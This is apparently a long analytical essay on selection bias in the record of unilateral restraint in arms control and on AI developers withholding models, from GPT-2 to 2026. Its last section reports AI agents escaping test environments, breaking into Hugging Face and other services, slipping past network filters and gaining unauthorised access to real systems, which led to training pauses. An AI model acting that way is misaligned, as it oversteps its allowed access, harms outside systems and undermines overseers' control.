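
Selection bias is the distortion that results from choosing cases in a way that depends on their outcomes. A doctor who asks only the surviving patients about a risky operation will hear that it went well. The six episodes compared above have a similar problem because historians had already singled them out, often for their consequences.

The bias affects two questions that writers on restraint often confuse. The famous cases probably make it look too common for a rival to answer a unilateral step. They probably also make it look too rare for governments and companies to hold back at all, because people seldom write about things that nobody built.

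### How an episode gets into the record

A halt that ends in a treaty leaves behind negotiators' memoirs, anniversaries and a text that lawyers still cite, while one that the rival ignores may leave only a few newspaper reports. Much has been written about Kennedy's speech of June 1963, but few people outside the field know that the Soviet Union stopped testing in March 1958 and the United States went ahead with its Pacific test series anyway. Gorbachev's test halt is an exception, since historians study almost everything he did, including this halt, which Washington refused to join.

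Outsiders learn of secret restraint only if someone discloses it, as de Klerk did when he revealed that South Africa had built and dismantled nuclear bombs. If a government designs a weapon, decides against building it and destroys the records, historians will not count the decision. Secrecy can also make a country look restrained when it isn't. Anyone compiling a list in 1985 could have counted the Soviet signature on the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention as a success, because the Soviet biological weapons program was continuing in secret.

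Governments are also more willing to give up weapons they do not much want, such as the American germ weapons that most officers disliked. Abandoned weapons are therefore weak evidence of whether a government would give up one it needed. But hindsight can exaggerate this effect. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argues that when a state drops a promising technology over cost, risk or moral doubt, people often wrongly conclude that it could never have worked, and that the state would have raced for it if it had.

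Governments also choose when to act. Bidgood and Revill advise those that want a reply to act when the other side is at a similar stage of modernisation. If governments followed that advice, more of their steps would draw replies, even if rivals became no easier to persuade. But some offers are made for show. In 1954 a British diplomat proposed a halt to nuclear tests because he thought the Soviets would refuse it. Such offers add failures to the record, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

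Finally, people who write about AI choose cases that suit their arguments. Maas recounts that the computer scientist Bill Joy drew on nuclear and biological arms control in 2000 to argue for "relinquishment" of technologies he considered too dangerous. A writer who wants AI developers to slow down can cite Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, or Asilomar, the 1975 conference at which biologists agreed on limits to genetic engineering. A writer who thinks a slowdown is hopeless can cite the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

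### A worked example

Suppose governments have carried out 40 unilateral halts and rivals answered 10 of them. Suppose also that historians remember 80% of the answered halts but only 20% of the unanswered ones.

| | Answered | Unanswered | Total | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halts that took place | 10 | 30 | 40 | 25% |
| Halts that historians remember | 8 | 6 | 14 | 57% |

A researcher who carefully read every surviving account would conclude that restraint usually gets an answer, when in fact it goes unanswered three times out of four. More reading would not correct the error, because the surviving accounts leave out 24 of the unanswered halts.

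The error depends only on the ratio between the two rates of remembering, here 4 to 1. Rates of 40% and 10% would leave fewer cases but the same 57%. Anyone who knew the ratio could correct the error by dividing the observed odds (8 to 6) by four to get the true odds of 1 to 3, but nobody knows it. If historians remember answered halts twice as readily as unanswered ones, an observed rate of 57% implies a true rate of 40%. If the ratio is 8 to 1, the true rate is about 14%.

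Even the true rate covers only the halts that governments chose to make. Suppose governments considered a halt on 60 other occasions but dropped the idea because they expected nothing in return, and that rivals would have answered three of those halts. Adding these to the 40 actual halts gives a rate of 13%. A government asking whether a halt would work in unpromising conditions should look at the 60 occasions, where the rate is 5%, but historians cannot observe them.

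Recent cases offer a crude check, since they have had less time to fade from memory. None of the three recent steps described earlier (Russia's 2019 missile moratorium, the 2022 American pledge on anti-satellite tests and Russia's 2025 offer to keep New START's limits) brought a matching commitment from the main rival. Of the five older steps that a rival could see at the time, all but the Soviet test halt brought a matching step or a treaty on the same weapons within about three years. We would expect this pattern if people forget failures, but also if relations between the great powers have got worse, as they have. Eight cases are too few to separate the two explanations.

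Selective memory can also create false patterns among the remembered cases. Suppose that rivals respond to 20 of 50 large sacrifices but only 5 of 50 small ones, so that a larger sacrifice does help. Suppose too that historians remember every large sacrifice, but remember a small one only if a rival responded. They will then remember 50 large sacrifices, 40% of which succeeded, and just five small ones, all of which succeeded, so small sacrifices will seem to work every time. In the six cases above, the size of a sacrifice seemed to be a poor guide to whether a rival believed it. This effect may explain some of that impression, since historians would probably have forgotten a small step like Kennedy's if Khrushchev had not responded.

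### Lists of technologies that nobody pursued

Several people interested in AI have tried to make fuller lists. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment, with subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well it would transfer to advanced AI. He says many of them still need analysis.

His definition is broad. The Verfassungsblog essay includes mechanised sawmills in England, which investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. It also includes the Soviet committee that ended OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network, and the physicist Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb, which nobody built. These cases show that many different things can stop a technology, but most were not restraint in the sense of choosing to forgo something useful.

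Some of the explanations are also doubtful. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in the United States to a preference for petrol cars, which were seen as more masculine and better suited to touring, though weak batteries seem at least as likely a cause. He counts Project Westford, an American plan to put half a billion copper needles in orbit to reflect radio signals, as abandoned. But engineers put the needles into orbit in 1963 and used them to send messages, and communications satellites soon made the method unnecessary.

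In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts uses a narrower test. She lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value, but whose progress or uptake is far slower than it could be because of concerns about safety or ethics. She names nine categories, including nuclear energy, fracking, human cloning and geoengineering, and leaves the list open. One example is the American drug regulator's ban, from the 1970s to the 2000s, on human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. She concludes that slowing a technology out of caution is common.

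Her list also includes nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, though she adds "or maybe these just aren't useful". Her doubt matters for any argument from arms control, because a rival's reaction matters most for the weapons on her list, whereas a regulator that stops a vaccine trial isn't trying to send a rival a signal.

AI Impacts itself has the strictest rule for what counts as a case. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers situations in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology, but held back over harms that would not directly affect it. Researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking others and reading, then choose a promising one to study. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases they have investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately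 infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It also lists 11 plausible cases they have not investigated and three more in which the actors may have had reasons other than concern for others.

| List | What qualifies | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Maas | Delay, restraint or abandonment, for almost any reason | About 160 candidates, many unexamined |
| Grace | Valuable technology slowed over safety or ethics | Nine named categories |
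| AI Impacts | Large expected gain forgone over harm to others | 3 investigated, 11 plausible |

The counts fall sharply as the rule for inclusion gets stricter. Grace works at AI Impacts, and both AI Impacts lists include nuclear power, geoengineering, fracking and recreational drugs, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

It is also unclear who could have captured the value in the three investigated cases. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but no company could collect that sum by cooling the planet. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this uncertainty as the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. The group can't tell whether the temptation was closer to ten billion dollars or a trillion.

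All three searches started from examples of restraint, so none can show how common restraint is. To estimate that, someone would have to list tempting and dangerous technologies without knowing what became of them, and then count how many went ahead.

### Counting nuclear programmes

The record of nuclear weapons programmes is closer to complete, because a programme needs large plants and is hard to hide for ever. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) found 31 countries known to have at least explored a weapons programme since the late 1930s, ten of which acquired deliverable weapons. Such counts involve judgement. Two summaries of Bleek's paper give different numbers, 17 and 16, for the countries that went as far as launching a programme, and Bleek wrote the paper partly to show where his classifications differ from those of other scholars.

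Maas writes that most of the 31 to 38 nuclear programmes that states undertook or considered came to nothing. This is true of countries that explored the idea, since 21 of Bleek's 31 never got a bomb. But of the 17 countries that launched a programme, only 7 (41%) stopped before getting a bomb. Adding South Africa, which built its bombs and then dismantled them, makes it 8. The first calculation counts a country that only discussed a bomb and a country that spent heavily on one equally as restraint, though they gave up very different things.

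The count can also include every country. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, observes that legally forswearing nuclear weapons is "far more common than not among nations". However, most of those nations had no realistic route to a bomb.

Some definitions exclude famous cases. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan transferred their inherited Soviet warheads to Russia, and many writers cite them as examples of disarmament. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons*, which builds on Bleek's work, does not count them as ever having possessed nuclear weapons, because they never had operational control of the warheads. The dataset classes a country as "pursuing" weapons if it has an active programme to acquire them or to become able to build them at short notice. A country that stops just short of building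 a weapon may therefore count as restrained in one dataset and as pursuing weapons in another.

In *Never Say Never Again*, the nuclear policy specialist Ariel Levite describes "nuclear hedging", in which a state keeps the ability to build a bomb without building one. Hedging is much less reassuring to a rival than dismantling, but a count of countries without bombs includes both kinds of state.

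The datasets are still useful because they include countries that most people have forgotten. Forecasters in the 1960s expected dozens of nuclear states, and nine exist today. Müller and Schmidt (2010), in *The Little Known Story of De-Proliferation*, argue that the spread of nuclear weapons looks different once one counts every country that worked on them, including those that stopped. Someone who studied only the nine would think that states that start working on nuclear weapons go on to build them.

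Much of this research is about pressure and bargains, however, so it is poor evidence on unilateral steps. Levite gives the United States most of the credit for the small number of nuclear states. Petrovics (2021), in *The Right Tool*, compiled data on weapons-seeking states from 1945 to 2012 and found that cooperative offers with lasting peacetime commitments did most to encourage them to turn back, while coercion sometimes had the opposite effect. A state that gives up its programme in return for such a commitment is making a deal rather than acting unilaterally. Scheinman (2021) adds that any judgement about why states build bombs rests on a very small sample, because so few have done it.

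### Recording the exchanges nobody remembers

Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman avoided part of the problem in their 1990 study of the United States, the Soviet Union and China by using event data. Coders for such datasets use newspapers and other public reports to record what governments do to one another each day, from threats and expulsions to trade deals and friendly speeches, and score each event on a scale from hostile to cooperative. They record a concession without waiting to see what happens next, so one that goes nowhere is recorded in the same way as one that leads to a treaty.

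Goldstein and Freeman added up the scores over regular intervals and used statistical models to test whether one government's behaviour helped to predict another's a little later. The models accounted for each government's tendency to continue its own past behaviour, because two countries can both grow friendlier without responding to each other. Goldstein and Freeman found that Washington and Moscow generally reciprocated. This is better evidence for reciprocity than any list of famous cases, and it fits Osgood's view that small steps can prompt a response.

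Event data are less useful for studying halts. Most of the events are minor, so the average response to something like a warmer speech may be a poor guide to how a government would respond if another scrapped its arsenal. Restraint also consists largely of things that do not happen, so coders can record the announcement of a test halt as one event but have nothing to record on the days without a test. Coders also rely on newspapers, so they miss secret steps. Even when a model detects a reply, it does not show whether the government that replied had come to trust the other. Researchers still use the method, and *Atomic Ambiguity* (Mehta and Mattiacci 2021), for instance, applies it to the link between international cooperation and nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb without having done so.

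### Does history prove that restraint works?

AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* presents nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials as technologies for which "a long term pause has been achieved through our current institutions". These cases are fair evidence that such pauses are possible, but not of how likely they are, because the researchers had gone looking for technologies that people resisted. People sometimes make the mistake of treating a list of successes like this as proof that restraint works.

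A pause can also last for decades and still be a mistake. AI Impacts estimates that limits on nuclear power cause thousands of deaths a year, and the researcher who drew the lessons from these cases thinks public support for the current safety rules is gravely mistaken. None of the three cases involved a state trying to reassure an enemy, so they give little support to the claim that a rival would respond to restraint.

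A single good counterexample would disprove the opposite claim, that nobody has ever held back a useful technology, even if the search that found it was biased. Human challenge trials are a strong candidate. AI Impacts argues that they might have brought Covid vaccines into use more than a month earlier, saving many thousands of lives, yet nobody ran one for a Covid vaccine until regulators had approved several by the usual route. Someone could still defend the claim by insisting that any technology people gave up cannot have been very useful, but then no evidence could count against it.

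People who call technology inevitable often mean only that someone will build a useful thing sooner or later, and delay does not refute that. Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, gives arguments on both sides. Inventors explore a vast range of possibilities haphazardly, and early leads can last by chance. But there may be few useful possibilities and many routes to them. The history of penicillin is consistent with either view. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but Grace points out that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

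A still narrower claim, that no government gives up a decisive military advantage while a rival is pursuing the same thing, is harder to dismiss. The germ weapons, the South African bombs and the nuclear shells of 1991 do not refute it, because their owners had little use for them. Gorbachev's withdrawal of tank divisions from Germany comes closer, since it gave up much of the Soviet capacity for surprise attack, but he kept a large army and thousands of nuclear weapons. None of these cases is a clear counterexample, perhaps because the claim is true, or because governments have rarely faced the choice or have made it in secret.

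### What a better sample would need

A better sample would need a rule for finding cases that does not depend on what happened afterwards. Nuclear testing comes closest to allowing this, because seismologists and governments have listed nearly all the tests. A researcher could find every long gap in each country's testing, whether or not anyone gave it a name, then check which gaps were deliberate and whether the rival slowed its own testing afterwards. Someone who does not yet know how the rival responded should judge how much each country gave up by halting, since knowing that a halt worked can make it look like a bigger sacrifice.

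Researchers would have to search archives for halts that governments considered and rejected. American papers are far easier to consult than Russian or Chinese ones, so restraint by closed governments will continue to look rarer than it is. Lists of secret programmes will also keep growing as retired officials disclose more of them.

Some conclusions do not depend on a fair sample. The American renunciation of 1969 alone shows that a government can carry out its promise in front of reporters and still fail to convince its rival's officers. Bush and Gorbachev's exchange alone shows that a large reply can come within days. Comparisons within a single case do not need a fair sample either. Shultz and Weinberger drew opposite conclusions from the same Soviet concessions, and that contrast would be just as informative if historians had chosen the case at random.

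These cases cannot show that rivals usually respond to restraint, or how much private notice changes the chance of a response. They are also weaker evidence than they seem that rivals are more likely to believe a signal when relations are warm, because governments may seldom attempt a large unilateral step towards an enemy they think they cannot persuade. If so, the record contains hardly any of the cases that a government facing a hostile rival most needs to know about.

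## What have AI developers withheld, and how was it read?

AI developers have also held back models they had already trained. As with secret halts by states, outsiders know only of the disclosed cases. In those cases, the company kept the model from the public for weeks, months or longer, usually saying that it feared misuse. Some rivals copied this caution, while others rushed out their own products.

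A company that withholds a model still has it, so it gives up less than a state that destroys a weapon. It loses income, attention and perhaps its lead. Its rivals worry about losing customers, staff and investors to a company that moves first, rather than about an attack, so they want to know whether a company that holds back today will still do so next month.

### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose on many subjects. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed ways people might misuse it, such as writing fake news, impersonating others and automating abuse or spam. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full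 model, the training code and the data.

The researchers called the decision "an experiment" and said they were not sure it was right. They admitted that others could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many organisations would publish one at first and to give the field time to discuss what it should publish.

OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four stages. A model's number of parameters, the values it learns in training, gives a rough idea of its ability. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

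| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

OpenAI said it released the full GPT-2 model partly because the last doubling in size had made the text only slightly more convincing. In OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explained that the company released the model in stages to see how people used each smaller version before it released a larger one. OpenAI also gave researchers at four institutions early access to the larger versions under legal agreements. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda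 by training it further on their own texts.

OpenAI's staff also watched websites and forums where people had organised disinformation and harassment. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but almost no sign of anyone trying. The staff attributed this talk to press coverage of the announcement, so the warning had attracted the attention of some of the people it was about. The talk had declined by mid-May. The staff acknowledged that they could not watch governments or skilled criminal groups this way.

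The delay gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text, with modest results. By November OpenAI had a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and that 100 of every 10,000 articles on a website came from GPT-2. It would flag 95 of the GPT-2 articles and 495 of the human ones, so people would have written about five in six of the articles it flagged. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

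Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking publicity when it withheld the full GPT-2 model in 2019, while people working on AI policy mostly approved, according to a retrospective by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human could spread fake news too, and asked whether people should stop making babies. Matt Gardner, a language researcher, complained that journalists had seen the large model before any researcher he knew of, The Next Web reported. Anima Anandkumar, a director of machine-learning research at Nvidia, called the approach counterproductive, according to VentureBeat. In the same discussion, Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage of OpenAI answered that they were not highly confident that people would use the model more for good than for harm.

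The critics had a point, because a laboratory that wanted only attention would have done the same thing in February. A model too dangerous to publish makes a better story than a larger version of an old one. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so it lost little income by waiting. But the concern was not absurd at the time. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching a dialogue model's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence, and being "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about unicorns. A publicity seeker would also have had little reason to spend nine months negotiating legal agreements and publishing findings that made the model look less dangerous than the headlines had.

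### What other laboratories did about GPT-2

Several developers followed OpenAI's example. The software company Hugging Face published a chatbot based on GPT-2 but held back its largest version. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington at first withheld the larger versions of GROVER, a similar model, and AI21 Labs released a text generator only as large as those already public. The clearest case of reciprocation was that of Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, who announced that he had reproduced GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI. After talking to OpenAI and other researchers, he kept it private.

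Other developers built models at least as large as GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding its full version. By August 2019 Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2. Later that month two master's students at Brown University, with no previous experience of language modelling, released their own 1.5-billion-parameter version. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that the computing, which Google provided, was worth about $50,000. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on GPT-2 being hard to reproduce, that they had shown it was not, and that defenders needed such models to detect fake text. OpenAI withheld its full model for nine months, but the public had access to a model of that size after about six. By November other developers had released larger language models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field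 an example of a complete staged release.

Solaiman and colleagues also reported that OpenAI had trouble tracking other developers' progress, a problem familiar from arms control. Before the announcement, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon others would build similar systems. Afterwards, it largely failed to find out how far attempts to copy GPT-2 had got. It had spoken to more than five groups that had succeeded, but often did not know whom to ask. It had to rely on these conversations because it had no equivalent of the seismometers that let the United States count Soviet nuclear tests.

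Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, reconsidered the GPT-2 decision five years later, after moving to its rival Anthropic. By then, anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Clark compared forecasting AI risks to trading in financial markets, where a person can be right about what will happen but wrong about when.

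In March 2025 OpenAI itself described its caution over GPT-2 as the product of an older way of thinking, in which AI would advance in sudden jumps. Fortune (2025) reported that Brundage, who had since left the company, accused it of rewriting its history. He regarded the staged release as an early example of the gradual deployment that OpenAI now said it favoured. Like the Russian officials who reinterpreted the promises of 1991, OpenAI had changed its account of what its restraint meant. Robert Trager, who has also modelled diplomatic signals between states, told Fortune that gradual deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time. GPT-2's release in four sizes was closer to that than most later releases.

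### The chatbots of 2022

In 2022 at least two companies had chatbots that they did not offer to the public. One was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to make such systems safe. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. Amodei thought the world had "probably" gained a few months, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). He called the decision "very commercially expensive" because Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI.

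Amodei said this more than three years later, after chatbots had become a huge business, which few people expected in 2022. When someone at OpenAI suggested that ChatGPT might attract a million users, colleagues called the figure wildly optimistic, according to Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024). ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. What a delay reveals about a company depends on how much the company expected to lose, and Anthropic may have expected to lose far less than it did.

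Amodei's explanation suggests the opposite, because if he feared that Claude would set off a race, he must have expected it to attract attention. But Anthropic would also have waited if it doubted the demand for chatbots or lacked the computing power to serve millions of people. In February 2023, a month before it released Claude, Anthropic announced that Google would supply it with cloud computing. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these reasons mattered.

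Anthropic did not announce at the time that it was holding Claude back. But Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was developing a chatbot and told their staff to launch one within weeks. Roose (2023), in *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, reported that OpenAI's workers had spent the year preparing a more advanced model, GPT-4, when an executive told them in mid-November 2022 to release a chatbot based on an older model in two weeks.

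Anthropic withheld its model to avoid a race, but if *The Atlantic*'s account is right, the model helped to start one. OpenAI had learned that Anthropic had built a chatbot but not that Anthropic had decided to withhold it. Announcing the delay might have helped, but every competitor would then have learned that Anthropic had a working chatbot, and they would have had only Anthropic's word that it would wait.

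Google announced a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but opened it only to limited tests. In 2022 one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, became convinced that LaMDA was capable of sentient thought, and Google dismissed him, according to Cybernetic Forests' *What Was ChatGPT?*. After ChatGPT appeared, Google's AI research head, Jeff Dean, told employees that the company had to move more conservatively than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose, CNBC reported. Google also earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, which a chatbot that answered questions directly might have undercut. Either caution or a wish to protect its search business could explain why Google held LaMDA back, and rivals do not seem to have taken the delay as a promise.

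ChatGPT made large companies worry more about having no chatbot than about releasing a bad one. Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay in 2016 after users goaded it into posting abuse, and for years afterwards a bad chatbot was the greater risk. In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". By February ChatGPT had more than 30 million users, and that month Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. A factual error in the promotional material helped wipe about $100 billion from the market value of Google's parent company in a day, but Google still opened Bard to the public in March.

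After November 2022, a company that withheld a chatbot would have given up a share of a market it knew existed. Withholding one would therefore have been a stronger signal of restraint than a few months earlier, but by then the large developers had stopped withholding them.

### Was Claude's delay a costly signal?

In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, a study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. It applied Quek's four kinds of cost to AI. For example, a public commitment to test models ties a company's hands, while building test facilities is a sunk cost. One of its three case studies covered private companies' release of language models.

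Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared how two companies had tried to show responsibility. OpenAI had published a "system card", a report on a model's abilities and risks, alongside GPT-4. Anthropic had delayed releasing Claude until another company released something similar. They thought the delay showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. They classed the delay as an instalment cost because, for as long as Anthropic waited, it lost potential revenue that it could not recover.

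This reading is reasonable but generous. The study defines costly signals as statements or actions that would harm the sender if it backed down. Anthropic had made no public promise to hold Claude back, so releasing it early would have done the company little harm. Before ChatGPT, hardly anyone outside the company could have seen the signal. The argument about lost revenue is stronger, provided that Anthropic expected the revenue, because a company bent on market share would have hated to give it up. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also warn that companies may think about costs differently from governments. A government might see only lost sales in Claude's delay, while the company might also see a reputation for safety that could later help it win cautious customers.

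Toner was on OpenAI's board when the study appeared. In an email seen by the *New York Times* and described by Futurism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had reprimanded her and that the paper endangered OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He then spoke to board members individually about replacing her. When they compared these conversations, they concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as supporting her removal, according to an account by Charles Duhigg in the *New Yorker*, which The Decoder summarises in *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone.

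The board dismissed Altman that November. He returned within five days under pressure from the staff and from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Toner lost her seat. According to Fortune (2024), she later said that the conflict came to a head after the paper, but that the four members who voted against him had stopped believing him after years of similar episodes. The paper therefore probably set off the break but was not its main cause.

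Anthropic had said very little about Claude's delay, but once outside analysts praised it, OpenAI's chief executive read the praise as criticism that a regulator might use against him. The Soviet Union's test halt had similarly embarrassed Washington, and American officials had also responded by attacking the message. No one at OpenAI seems to have concluded that the company could now slow down.

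Anthropic's leaders had repeatedly given early investors, staff and others the impression that the company would release only models weaker than the best available, according to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its competitors' best models. According to the post, the company never clearly acknowledged a change of policy. Because the understanding was informal, outsiders could not point to a written commitment that Anthropic had broken.

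### Cloned voices and open weights

In 2023 and 2024, three large companies announced that they could copy a person's voice from a few seconds of recorded speech, but declined to release the software. Meta described its model, Voicebox, in June 2023 but withheld the model and the code because of possible misuse. In March 2024 OpenAI presented Voice Engine, which needed a 15-second sample, and limited it to a small group of partners, noting the risks in an election year. A few months later Microsoft said it had no plans to build its model, VALL-E 2, into a product or open it to the public.

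The start-up ElevenLabs had offered voice cloning to the public since January 2023, and users soon made celebrities appear to say hateful things. A year later, a political consultant used an imitation of President Biden's voice in phone calls urging people in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary. The larger companies' restraint did not keep the technology from the public or persuade ElevenLabs, which did add safeguards, to withdraw it.

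Withholding these models probably cost the companies little. Fraudulent calls made with their software could have led to lawsuits and bad press, and voice cloning was a small market compared with their main products. OpenAI also used Voice Engine to produce the ready-made voices it sold to customers, so it earned money from the model while withholding its riskiest use. The announcements still let all three companies show off their research, and an unscrupulous company of the same size might well have made the same choice.

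OpenAI twice delayed the release of an open-weight model in 2025. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Altman had first promised the model for early summer, but in June he postponed it because the researchers had found something unexpected. On 11 July he postponed it again, saying that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and could not take the weights back once they were out.

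A staged release lasts only as long as the developer can keep the model secure. In 2022, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, planned to let people use the model on the company's computers before it published the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days after the first release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

OpenAI published its open-weight models on 5 August 2025, less than four weeks after the second postponement. In the meantime, its researchers had trained a version for biological and cyber misuse to see how dangerous it could become, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, in the same week as Altman's announcement, and other Chinese developers released more before August. A company worried about looking weak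 beside Kimi K2 would also have wanted extra time, although a few weeks are too short to improve a model much. The published tests make the safety explanation more convincing, because OpenAI could easily have given the same reason without publishing any tests.

### Mythos and restricted access in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. The company had judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. Instead it gave selected technology companies access through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems before other developers built similar models.

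Critics again suspected hype, and a security expert quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* dismissed the warnings as such. An industry source worried that Anthropic had set a precedent that might bind the whole sector. Anthropic pointed to its report, a month into the project, that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla had fixed 271 problems in Firefox while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

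Such results are much better evidence of danger than anything OpenAI could show in February 2019, because a software company knows whether its own product had a vulnerability. They do not settle why Anthropic restricted the model. A company short of computing power would also limit access to an expensive model, and one seeking business customers would welcome 50 large ones trying it first. Outsiders also have to take some of Anthropic's figures on trust. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results for those later models. It adds that such practices are common in the industry, and that Anthropic disclosed more about some matters than OpenAI and Google did.

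By early July Anthropic had made Fable available. Sceptics asked why it would release Fable at all if Mythos was so dangerous. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* discusses this question and calls the company's behaviour "quite understandable". A company can withhold a model while partners repair the worst flaws, then release a related one, without contradicting itself. But a company that wanted people to notice its restraint before a launch could have done the same.

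The White House imposed restrictions on Mythos and Fable and later dropped them. An article discussed in CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI's frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) criticised how little the public knew about the way officials evaluated and approved releases, including Fable and OpenAI's Sol. If a government can delay a release in private, a rival can no longer assume that the company chose to wait. Some apparently voluntary restraint may be compliance, which reveals little about what the company would do if it were free to choose.

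## Can a pause in AI training work as a signal?

A developer that stops training its next model gives its rivals time to catch up, so a pause in training should reveal more about how much the company cares about being ahead than holding back a finished model, which loses sales. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. Nearly all of these pauses followed accidents, though, and outsiders mostly learned about them from the companies, sometimes after the work had restarted.

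### What stopped and what went on

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

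OpenAI described these steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it was responding both to the attack and to early evidence that its unreleased model Astra had reached the highest cybersecurity risk level in its own safety rules. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI had restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

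A wider pause followed within weeks. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's network filters and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (inference means running a trained model). The Associated Press linked the pause instead to incidents in the summer, when OpenAI agents probed American government websites. OpenAI promised not to resume until it was confident in additional safeguards, and it shelved the October release of a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It is less clear when this pause ended. In November OpenAI was arranging for outsiders to study its largest reinforcement learning run, which suggests that such runs had resumed or soon would.

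Anthropic paused for similar reasons. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after someone mistakenly left an outside contractor's test environment connected to the internet. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic then stopped outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. For several weeks it also stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. By 31 August both kinds of test and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments still needed a manual review or better monitoring software.

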